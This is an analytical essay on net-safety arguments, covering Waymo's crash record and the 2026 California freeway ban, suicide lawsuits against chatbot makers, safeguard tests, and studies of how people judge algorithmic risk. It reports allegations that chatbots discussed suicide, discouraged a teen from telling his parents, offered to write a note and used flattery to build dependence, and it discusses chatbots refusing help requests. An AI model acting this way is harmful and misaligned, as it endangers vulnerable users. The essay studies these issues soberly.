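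For now, the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Cars that cut serious-injury crashes by 95% probably reduce deaths at least somewhat, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause so many of both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused these crashes, so the simulations don't measure how often the software would kill someone through a failure of its own, such as driving at speed into a road crew.

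### Software that keeps changing

Waymo's 82% figure combines every version of its software. The company pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few for each, and it points out that recent miles make up most of the total. The result has at least been stable. Jang cites an early peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, almost the same reduction as after 271 million.

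Past stability does not guarantee that the next update will be safe, but a rise in injury crashes would show up fairly quickly. At Waymo's present rate, a release that doubled the number of injury crashes would probably stand out after about 14 million miles, which the whole fleet drives in less than a month. If a release doubled only the serious ones, detecting the change would take some 800 million miles, or about four years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

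So for the worst harms, Waymo must rely on what it does before release. It tests each version against its own criteria and prepares a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says the crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is enough.

### From Phoenix to the November order

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. Problems began in Phoenix in April 2026. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, with statements by the California DMV.

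| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six Waymos in Phoenix pass ramp closure signs and enter freeway construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
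| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software, and begins to resume freeway operations on June 25 |
| Late July | Passengers return to freeways |
| November 5 | Three Waymos enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A Waymo tries to pass police cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| November 11 | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways; Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |

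According to the recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update was supposed to correct both faults and make the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of the service on July 29.

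On November 6, the police were running a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Video of the incident spread widely, but the DMV said the cars were a hazard because they repeatedly entered construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson describing these as zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

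Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and its recall report mentions none in April or May. It also voluntarily stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it wanted to "evaluate our performance".

The restriction lasts until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV had given no timetable when Potter wrote on November 18.

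### Whether the order contradicts the record

Waymo's crash figures and the DMV's order are compatible because the figures exclude freeways. Waymo says it has not driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and IIHS also excluded freeways. A company's cars can drive very well on city streets and still have a serious defect on another kind of road.

Adding freeways to the average would hardly have helped. If ten cars had entered construction zones and each had injured a worker, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 193, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Any regulator would want to act well before the tenth case.

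Nobody was hurt when the sixteen cars in the table entered construction zones, but that is weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had carried a one-in-six chance of a collision, all sixteen would have avoided one about 5% of the time.

The sixteen entries also date from only four days. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on Route 101 in November. We would expect such clustering from a common-cause failure. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, but that description fits individual human errors much better than it fits these clusters. Because of the clustering, the sixteen entries count as fewer than sixteen independent tests.

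What mattered most to the DMV was that the fault had come back. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo had already diagnosed the problem, rewritten the software and updated every car, so a promise of another update was less convincing. The update may have helped, since there were thirteen known entries in April and May and only three in more than three months after passengers returned. But the drop could also be due to fewer roadworks, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

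The DMV also kept the restriction narrow. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million street rides a week and to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. According to Inside Global Tech, the department can revoke a permit altogether over an "imminent hazard," as it had effectively done with Cruise. It did not need to go that far with Waymo, which had voluntarily stopped freeway driving in May and told Quartz (2026) that it had notified state and federal regulators, and there was no reason to distrust the company's account of its street driving.

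One weakness of the order is that the DMV's public statements do not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also crash into construction zones and sometimes kill workers there. The DMV objected to a known, repeated defect, and it apparently did not consider whether construction workers would be safer with human drivers passing them.

### The riders who go back to human drivers

Defenders of the net-safety argument can object that many passengers who lose their freeway ride will drive or take a taxi instead, and that people will be injured in crashes a Waymo would have avoided. In a July statement on the IIHS study, four months before the order, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association warned against overreacting to a single viral video when there were data from millions of miles (GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026)). Waymo estimated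 earlier in the year that its driving was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days.

That estimate covers all of Waymo's driving, and the harm from losing only the freeways is much smaller. The company's data page doesn't list freeway mileage separately, but if a tenth of its miles were on freeways, its cars drove about six million freeway miles in the fifteen weeks between late July and the order. If freeways are safer than streets for serious injuries by the same factor of 2.3 as for deaths, human drivers would have had about 0.55 serious-injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo is 95% safer on freeways too, its cars prevented about half a serious-injury crash.

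The risk from the three cars that entered the closure on Route 101 would cancel this benefit if each had about a one-in-six chance of seriously injuring someone. The true chance was probably lower, given that all sixteen known entries ended harmlessly. On these assumptions, the cars did slightly more good than harm on freeways even with the defect, so under a strict net-safety argument they would have stayed there.

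That conclusion is uncertain because the calculation uses the 95% figure from city streets and a guess at the freeway mileage. Waymo could replace both assumptions with data by publishing its freeway miles and crashes separately. It would also need to report how many active closures its cars passed, how many they entered, and how close they came to workers. The DMV could then compare those entries with how often human drivers enter closures, and a survey of former passengers could show how they travel now. On the same assumptions, a fifteen-week pause would add about half a serious-injury crash, an increase small enough to justify waiting to find out whether a second fix works.

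## Chatbots and suicide

Waymo and its critics disagree about how to adjust the figures, but they all have data on crashes and miles driven, and a human benchmark. Nobody has comparable data for chatbots. Bereaved families say that chatbots contributed to suicides, and some users say that a chatbot kept them alive. No researcher has measured whether people who use chatbots are more or less likely to die by suicide than they would otherwise have been.

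### The lawsuits

Most of the details below come from plaintiffs and their lawyers, and they are allegations.

The earliest cases concerned Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters that users can befriend. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the death in 2024 of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot. The chatbot allegedly discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to speak to his family or a professional. Adam Raine died in 2025 at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him.

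More suits followed. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. By mid-October, the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about sixteen suits against OpenAI in California, and one court is handling many of them together.

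One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems, and alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. If that is right, he was not already suicidal when he turned to the chatbot. But the lack of such a history is weak evidence of this because, as the psychiatrist Thomas Insel points out in *Chatbot Safety*, most people who die by suicide deny any such intention when clinicians ask them.

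State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and failed to discourage suicide. They also argue that OpenAI used flattering, human-sounding replies to make people dependent on the product.

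A deception claim like this does not depend on whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides. A drug company can sell a medicine that saves lives and still break the law by hiding its side effects. Similarly, Cruise lost its permits partly because it had omitted information.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that its filters had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked.

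Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan, announced that September, to strengthen protections for teenagers, make emergency services easier to reach, and let users name a trusted contact. The company also began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed its safety rules more consistently. Later that month it introduced parental controls that let a parent link to a teenager's account, restrict its use, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

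OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update that October reduced the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's rules by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, 91% of responses complied, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. The clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but this difference was 14 points.

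Legislators acted despite limited evidence. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), American states considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model with a warm and often flattering style. OpenAI first removed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these users needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. Others had grown attached to it.

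OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so this could still have been several hundred thousand people.

The safety case for retiring GPT-4o was fairly good. When clinicians compared responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Users had a safer replacement, as heart patients did when Medtronic stopped selling the Fidelis lead. But withdrawal can also do harm, as withdrawing breathing machines did, and users who have confided in GPT-4o for a year may not accept a substitute. It is unknown whether losing it hurt any of these users.

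The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model remained available through the company's *application programming interface* (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products.

### A billion users and 90,000 deaths

More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. That is about 9 per 100,000 people. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the world average, the expected number of deaths among them each year is

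*1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000*

even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. If each of these people used a chatbot on two days a week, chosen at random, about 26,000 of them would have used one on the day they died.

A count of deaths linked to chatbots therefore does not show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides overall. If chatbots changed the risk of suicide by 1% among a billion people, they would cause or prevent 900 deaths a year, which would not stand out from other changes in the suicide rate. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) note in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* that the American suicide rate rose by 5% between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. The same rise among a billion people would be 4,500 more deaths a year.

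People at risk may also be more likely to use chatbots. Insel cites an estimate that roughly half of people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. This doesn't show that treatment causes suicide, because people seek treatment when they are ill. Some people probably turn to chatbots for the same reason.

However, the base rate can't show whether a chatbot failed in a particular case. A transcript can show that a chatbot told a boy not to confide in his parents, and that would be a serious failure whatever the total number of suicides. But the transcripts that reach a court come only from conversations that ended badly, because someone who was stopped from attempting suicide by a conversation has no reason to sue.

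OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people a week. At the global average rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,400 were among the 1.2 million, more than 800 people would show such signs for every one who died, so the company cannot tell from these signs who will die.

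The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI's detection system inevitably raises some false alarms and misses some real cases. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT gave anyone suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey in which 5.2% of American adults, or about 13 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide.

To make a net-safety argument, a chatbot company would need to know how many of its users die by suicide and how much they had used the product. It would also need to know how many would have died if they had talked to a friend, a therapist or nobody instead. The company has records of use, but it usually doesn't learn of the deaths, and nobody knows how many would have happened without the chatbot.

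### Trials that measured symptoms

The best evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials, which measure how people feel afterwards. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to neither. After three weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had improved in both chatbot groups relative to the third group, by a modest 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety, well-being and a second measure of depression did not change significantly.

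The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and only 39% of those given the therapy chatbot completed all their sessions. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. At the world average suicide rate, we would expect about 0.0008 suicides among 147 people in three weeks, so the trial could not have detected even a huge effect on suicide.

The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o. The trial's result is compatible with the lawsuits' claims, since a model could improve most users' moods and still be dangerous for a few.

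*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts. Depressive symptoms consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. Developers built these chatbots for therapy, so the findings may not apply to a general chatbot that a teenager uses mainly for homework.

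The only direct claim that chatbots prevent suicides rests on users' own reports. The claim comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Elbarbary and colleagues write that 30 of the students, or 3%, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues write that these students said it had prevented a suicide attempt, a much stronger claim. Three percent is more than 300 times the world's yearly suicide rate. The students were unusually lonely and therefore probably at higher risk, but most of the 30 would almost certainly have survived without Replika. The chatbot may still have relieved their suffering.

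### Finding users in danger

Some companies try to detect users at risk and bring in a human. Glasner and colleagues studied a mental health chatbot called Sona. The second phase of their study included 650 users with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over 30 days, 172 of them triggered an alert, either through a questionnaire or by something they told the chatbot. Clinicians tried to contact them after 11.5 minutes on average but reached only 73. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the calls prevented harm.

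OpenAI would need 40,000 clinicians to do this for ChatGPT, assuming that 1.2 million people a week each got an hour with a clinician and that each clinician could work 30 such hours a week.

Insel describes a study in which Slingshot examined 20,000 real conversations with its therapy chatbot, Ash. A second AI system flagged 800 of them as high-risk. Ash's own safety system had caught 456 of these, and clinicians who reviewed the rest found another 80 that were truly high-risk. Ash had responded appropriately in all but three of those 80. Insel finds this reassuring, though Slingshot was testing its own product, and he acknowledges that the second AI system may have missed some cases. Nobody followed the users to find out what happened to them.

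### Tests that measured only responses

In most safety research, researchers write questions, send them to a chatbot and judge the replies, without involving people at risk. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in March 2026 to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions. Clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. The researchers put each question to each model 100 times through the ordinary app and 100 times through an API, which gave them 30,000 responses.

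The table shows the share of responses that directly answered the question. The last row, calculated from the published results, combines four questions that ask for advice or resources for someone who may be suicidal. Answering these directly is usually good.

| Type of question | Ordinary apps | API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Request for help | 86% | Almost 100% |

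The apps were much safer than the API for the most dangerous questions. A company that builds a product on one of these models may therefore expose users to answers that the model's own app would withhold. The apps also answered fewer requests for help, but Grok accounted for nearly all of that difference. The other four apps answered 98% of these requests.

Each test consisted of a single message, whereas the lawsuits mostly concern conversations that lasted weeks or months. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, report that chatbots do worse when users hint at suicide or reveal their feelings gradually, as teenagers often do. In one of the studies they review, unsafe content increased as the conversation went on. But those tests also used invented conversations.

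Even the standard for a good response is uncertain. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of 29 commercial chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. Zuromski and colleagues add that most chatbots in the same test offered emergency contacts, though often inaccurate ones. Giving a wrong number is a failure that is easy to correct, but Insel notes that there is little evidence that showing people the right number helps them.

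### What 3,466 teenagers reported

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a national survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. The survey found that 47.1% had had at least one of 13 harmful experiences with a chatbot, such as a request for personal information that made them uncomfortable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 14.7% of the teenagers said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

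The university's summary gives 47.1% in one place as the share of all the surveyed teenagers who had a harmful experience, and in another as the share of chatbot users who did. Only 60.2% of the teenagers had ever used a chatbot, so if the first version is right, 78% of users had a harmful experience.

The survey relied on teenagers' memories and interpretations, and nobody checked the conversations. Boys, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds were more likely to report many of the harms. The researchers found the result for heterosexual teenagers surprising, given earlier studies of online risk. Some respondents may have been joking, which can badly distort a survey's estimate of a rare experience. But even if half of the reports about suicidal thoughts were false, more than 6% of teenagers would still have had such an experience, which is too many to dismiss.

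Reports of benefit have a similar weakness. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of them found it helpful. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, and people often like advice that agrees with them, so these ratings may not show that the advice did any good.

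Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not show that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most of it comes from surveys at a single point in time. One study they cite followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that distress leads some teenagers to chatbots, though it doesn't rule out harm to a small number of them.

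### Whether liability would make chatbots less helpful

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that holding companies liable could leave suicidal people worse off. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, some because of stigma or fear that someone will send the police. Many talk more openly to a chatbot. If a company is liable whenever a death follows a conversation, it will protect itself by giving out a crisis number at the first sign of distress or ending the conversation. It will also have less reason to invest in better ways to detect suicide risk. Miers and Yeh propose public funding for this work and suggest that lawmakers consider a legal shield like the one that protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

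Other researchers share part of this concern. Schleider and Morris (2026) argue in *Debate* that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing the teenagers who need help. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None had called a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs, describes ChatGPT as a defective product whose design exploited users' vulnerabilities to keep them talking. If a company knows about a design fault and can fix it, the benefits to other users do not excuse leaving it in place, because those users could have had the same benefits from a safer version. The person who was hurt can then complain that the harm was avoidable. Mathias Habib's father accepts that AI will help cure cancer, but says that "none of that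 happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old".

This reply is convincing where a fix was available. OpenAI reduced undesired responses about suicide by an estimated 65% within about two months, so much of the problem was fixable. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the company knew how to fix it earlier and that the fault caused a particular death.

The results from Cantor and colleagues also weaken the claim that safer chatbots must be less helpful. Claude's app directly answered none of the 600 very-high-risk questions and all 400 requests for help, though it also answered 61% of the high-risk questions. Grok's app is closer to what Miers and Yeh fear, because it never directly answered a user who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. Both companies operate under much the same American law, so liability alone can't explain the difference.

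Miers and Yeh are right that a company should not have to prevent every suicide among its users. But many of the plaintiffs allege more narrowly that a chatbot encouraged suicide or discouraged someone from seeking help. A court could hold a company liable for that, and for leaving a known fault uncorrected, without punishing it just because its chatbot continued a conversation with a suicidal user. Companies would probably still be somewhat too cautious, since a jury would read an ambiguous conversation already knowing that the user had died. No-fault compensation, as for vaccines, would reduce companies' fear of jury verdicts, but someone would still have to decide which deaths qualified.

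### A study that would measure the net effect

Zuromski and colleagues propose following young people at high risk, such as those who have recently been in a psychiatric hospital. Participants would answer short questions several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to for support, and some would share their conversations with chatbots. Researchers could then see whether suicidal thoughts tend to come before or after chatbot use. They still could not separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of whatever led the person to use it that day.

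A randomized trial could test whether using chatbots for emotional support affects suicide risk. Researchers could recruit adults who already use chatbots this way and randomly assign half of them to stop for a year. Kuta and colleagues have asked a control group to avoid chatbots for emotional support, though only for three weeks. Everyone in the trial would have access to a clinician, and researchers would use hospital and death records to compare suicide attempts, deaths and use of treatment in the two groups.

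Suicides are too rare to be a trial's main outcome. At the world average rate, a trial would have to follow about 33 million people for a year to have 80% power to detect a 10% difference in suicides. In a high-risk group, attempts are far more common than deaths. If 10% of the people who stopped using chatbots attempted suicide during the year, a trial of about 6,400 people could detect a lower rate of 8% among those who continued.

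Only a chatbot company could run a trial with millions of people. It could randomly assign different safeguards to its users, with their consent, and link the results to public records. This would show which version of the chatbot was safer, but not whether using a chatbot is safer than not using one.

Any such study would need separate results for teenagers and adults, because an average could hide a shift of risk from one group to the other. Chatbots might prevent suicides among isolated adults and cause some among 13-year-olds. If so, companies could restrict teenagers' use without restricting adults', much as Britain continued to give older people AstraZeneca's vaccine but offered younger people an alternative.

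## Experiments on why one failure outweighs the statistics

Most people hear about a robotaxi crash or a suicide linked to a chatbot through one person's story, while the evidence for a technology usually comes as a rate. Psychologists began studying how people weigh such harms long before driverless cars existed, usually by giving volunteers an imaginary choice and telling them the exact risks. Some of the reactions they found are mistakes, but others would make sense outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the exact risks and an accident can reveal something about them.

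### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China what level of traffic risk they would accept. About half considered ordinary cars, and the rest considered a future in which cars drive themselves. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The risk of death that a given share of people would accept was four to five times lower for self-driving cars than for ordinary cars.

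In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths was 5.5 there and 4.7 in China, and the ratio for injuries was 4.0 and 2.4. To check the result another way, they told 120 young South Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. This group rated the risk of a ride about as acceptable as another group rated the risk with an average human taxi driver (4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale), though the self-driving taxi still frightened them more.

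The ratio has held up in a second country, but interviewers found their respondents in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, so neither sample represents its country. The absolute answers are also hard to take literally, because people evidently put up with far more danger on the road than they say they would. Half of the South Koreans would accept a yearly risk of death from human-driven cars of no more than 1 in 100,000, when the real risk was 8.5 in 100,000. In China the real risk was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept.

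If the ratio is what matters, Waymo may already be safe enough for these respondents. Being four to five times as safe means causing 75% to 80% less harm, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though it can't yet show the same for deaths. But people also have to believe the figures. Liu, Wang and Vincent told 565 Chinese and South Korean students about either a self-driving car exactly as safe as the average human driver or a human driver with the same record. The students trusted the self-driving car less, and this statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risk. They also feared it more, but their fear did not account for the lower acceptance. Perhaps some doubted that the car was as safe as the researchers said.

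### Drivers who rate themselves above average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,745 Americans. They asked half how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half the same about a human ride-hail driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents, the threshold in RAND's early-deployment policy.

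All participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. This fits Koopman's view that people compare a robotaxi with an imagined good driver.

An answer of 66% could be accurate. If a minority of drunk and reckless drivers cause most accidents, then most people really are safer than the average. To rule this out, the researchers asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which cannot be true of half the population. However, this second survey's question about cars was confusing, because it gave examples of cars that were 10% or 50% safer than the average human and then asked what percentage of drivers the car would have to beat.

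The researchers then tested whether overconfidence causes the strict demands. They recruited 1,925 people online and told half that most people overrate themselves. These people lowered their own ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers. But they demanded roughly as much of self-driving cars as the people who weren't told this. So although overconfidence predicts how safe people want the cars to be, it may not be the reason.

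The participants answered questions about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could be quite different. Many people do ride in self-driving cars, and Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week.

### Dropping an algorithm after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human's judgment over that of a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this tendency with 2,367 people. In three, participants read business students' application files and predicted how successful each student had been. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of information.

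Participants first saw the model's performance, their own, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger.

The human forecasts were less accurate than the model's every time, with errors 15% to 29% larger in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even for those who saw both sets of results, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

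Participants who saw only the model's results had some excuse for choosing the human. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated, but it missed the students' rankings by about 23 percentiles on average, and these participants didn't know that they would have done worse. Those who saw both sets of results did know, or should have, and they gave up money by choosing the human.

Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the airline experiment with 1,036 people. The result was clear even for those who had seen the model outperform human forecasts, a group for which the smaller original experiment had been inconclusive.

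Later research limits how far the finding applies. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. They note that other researchers had cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although its findings concerned people who had seen an algorithm err.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions. The review found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. For example, they tend to welcome it for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can't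 adjust its driving.

### A vaccine that kills five to save ten

*Omission bias* is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe an experiment they had published in 1990. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. The researchers asked participants for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

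Any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000 makes the child safer. Most participants gave a figure well below 9, and these reluctant participants averaged about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. Parents who had refused the whooping cough vaccine averaged 2.4 on a similar question, according to KVNF (2015), but that survey had only 103 replies, from readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine.

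These figures can be used to check roughly how far omission bias explains the withdrawal of RotaShield. By the National Research Council's estimates, the vaccine would have caused five or six deaths a year and prevented about 20. In the experiment, the same ratio would mean a vaccine that killed about 2.7 children in 10,000. The average reluctant participant would have accepted that vaccine, but the average objecting parent would have narrowly refused it. Omission bias of this size could have contributed to the withdrawal but probably was not enough to cause it alone.

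The bias shrank sharply when Baron and Ritov told participants that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. So people seem to object partly to creating new victims. The original paper, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, also found that people became more reluctant when they learned that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine. The overall risk was the same and no test could show which children were in the group, so this information should have made no difference.

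Other researchers have questioned how general the bias is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination studies demonstrate it. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, respond to this criticism and others. These include findings that people sometimes prefer harmful action to harmful inaction, and that some may simply prefer whatever is normal. Vaccination is normal for most parents, so a preference for the normal would lead them to vaccinate.

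### Safety products that injure

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm, a reaction researchers call *betrayal aversion*. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments on this that Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. Participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also chose a vaccine that failed to protect 2% of people over one that failed to protect only 1% but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

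Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine leaves 200 unprotected, while the second leaves 100 unprotected and harms one. The second is therefore safer if an unprotected person has more than a 1% chance of equally serious harm from the disease. People who chose the first vaccine made a mistake unless the disease was too rare or too mild to pose that much risk.

ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* describes a similar choice between two cars. Most participants avoided the car whose airbag was more likely to save a life, because that airbag also had a tiny chance of killing someone. Koehler and Gershoff, in *Safety First?*, found that this aversion weakened when people saw the risks presented visually or chose for somebody else. Regulators choose for other people, so they may be less prone to it than the public.

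Much of this evidence comes from the same two researchers. Economists found a similar effect in an investment game, where people invested about a third less if they could find out that a partner had betrayed them, even though the chance of betrayal was the same. It is less clear how well the idea fits driverless taxis, because most passengers probably use them for transport rather than protection. Shariff and colleagues suspect that companies' repeated promises of safety make each fatal crash feel like a betrayal, but did not test this.

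### Named victims and warning signs

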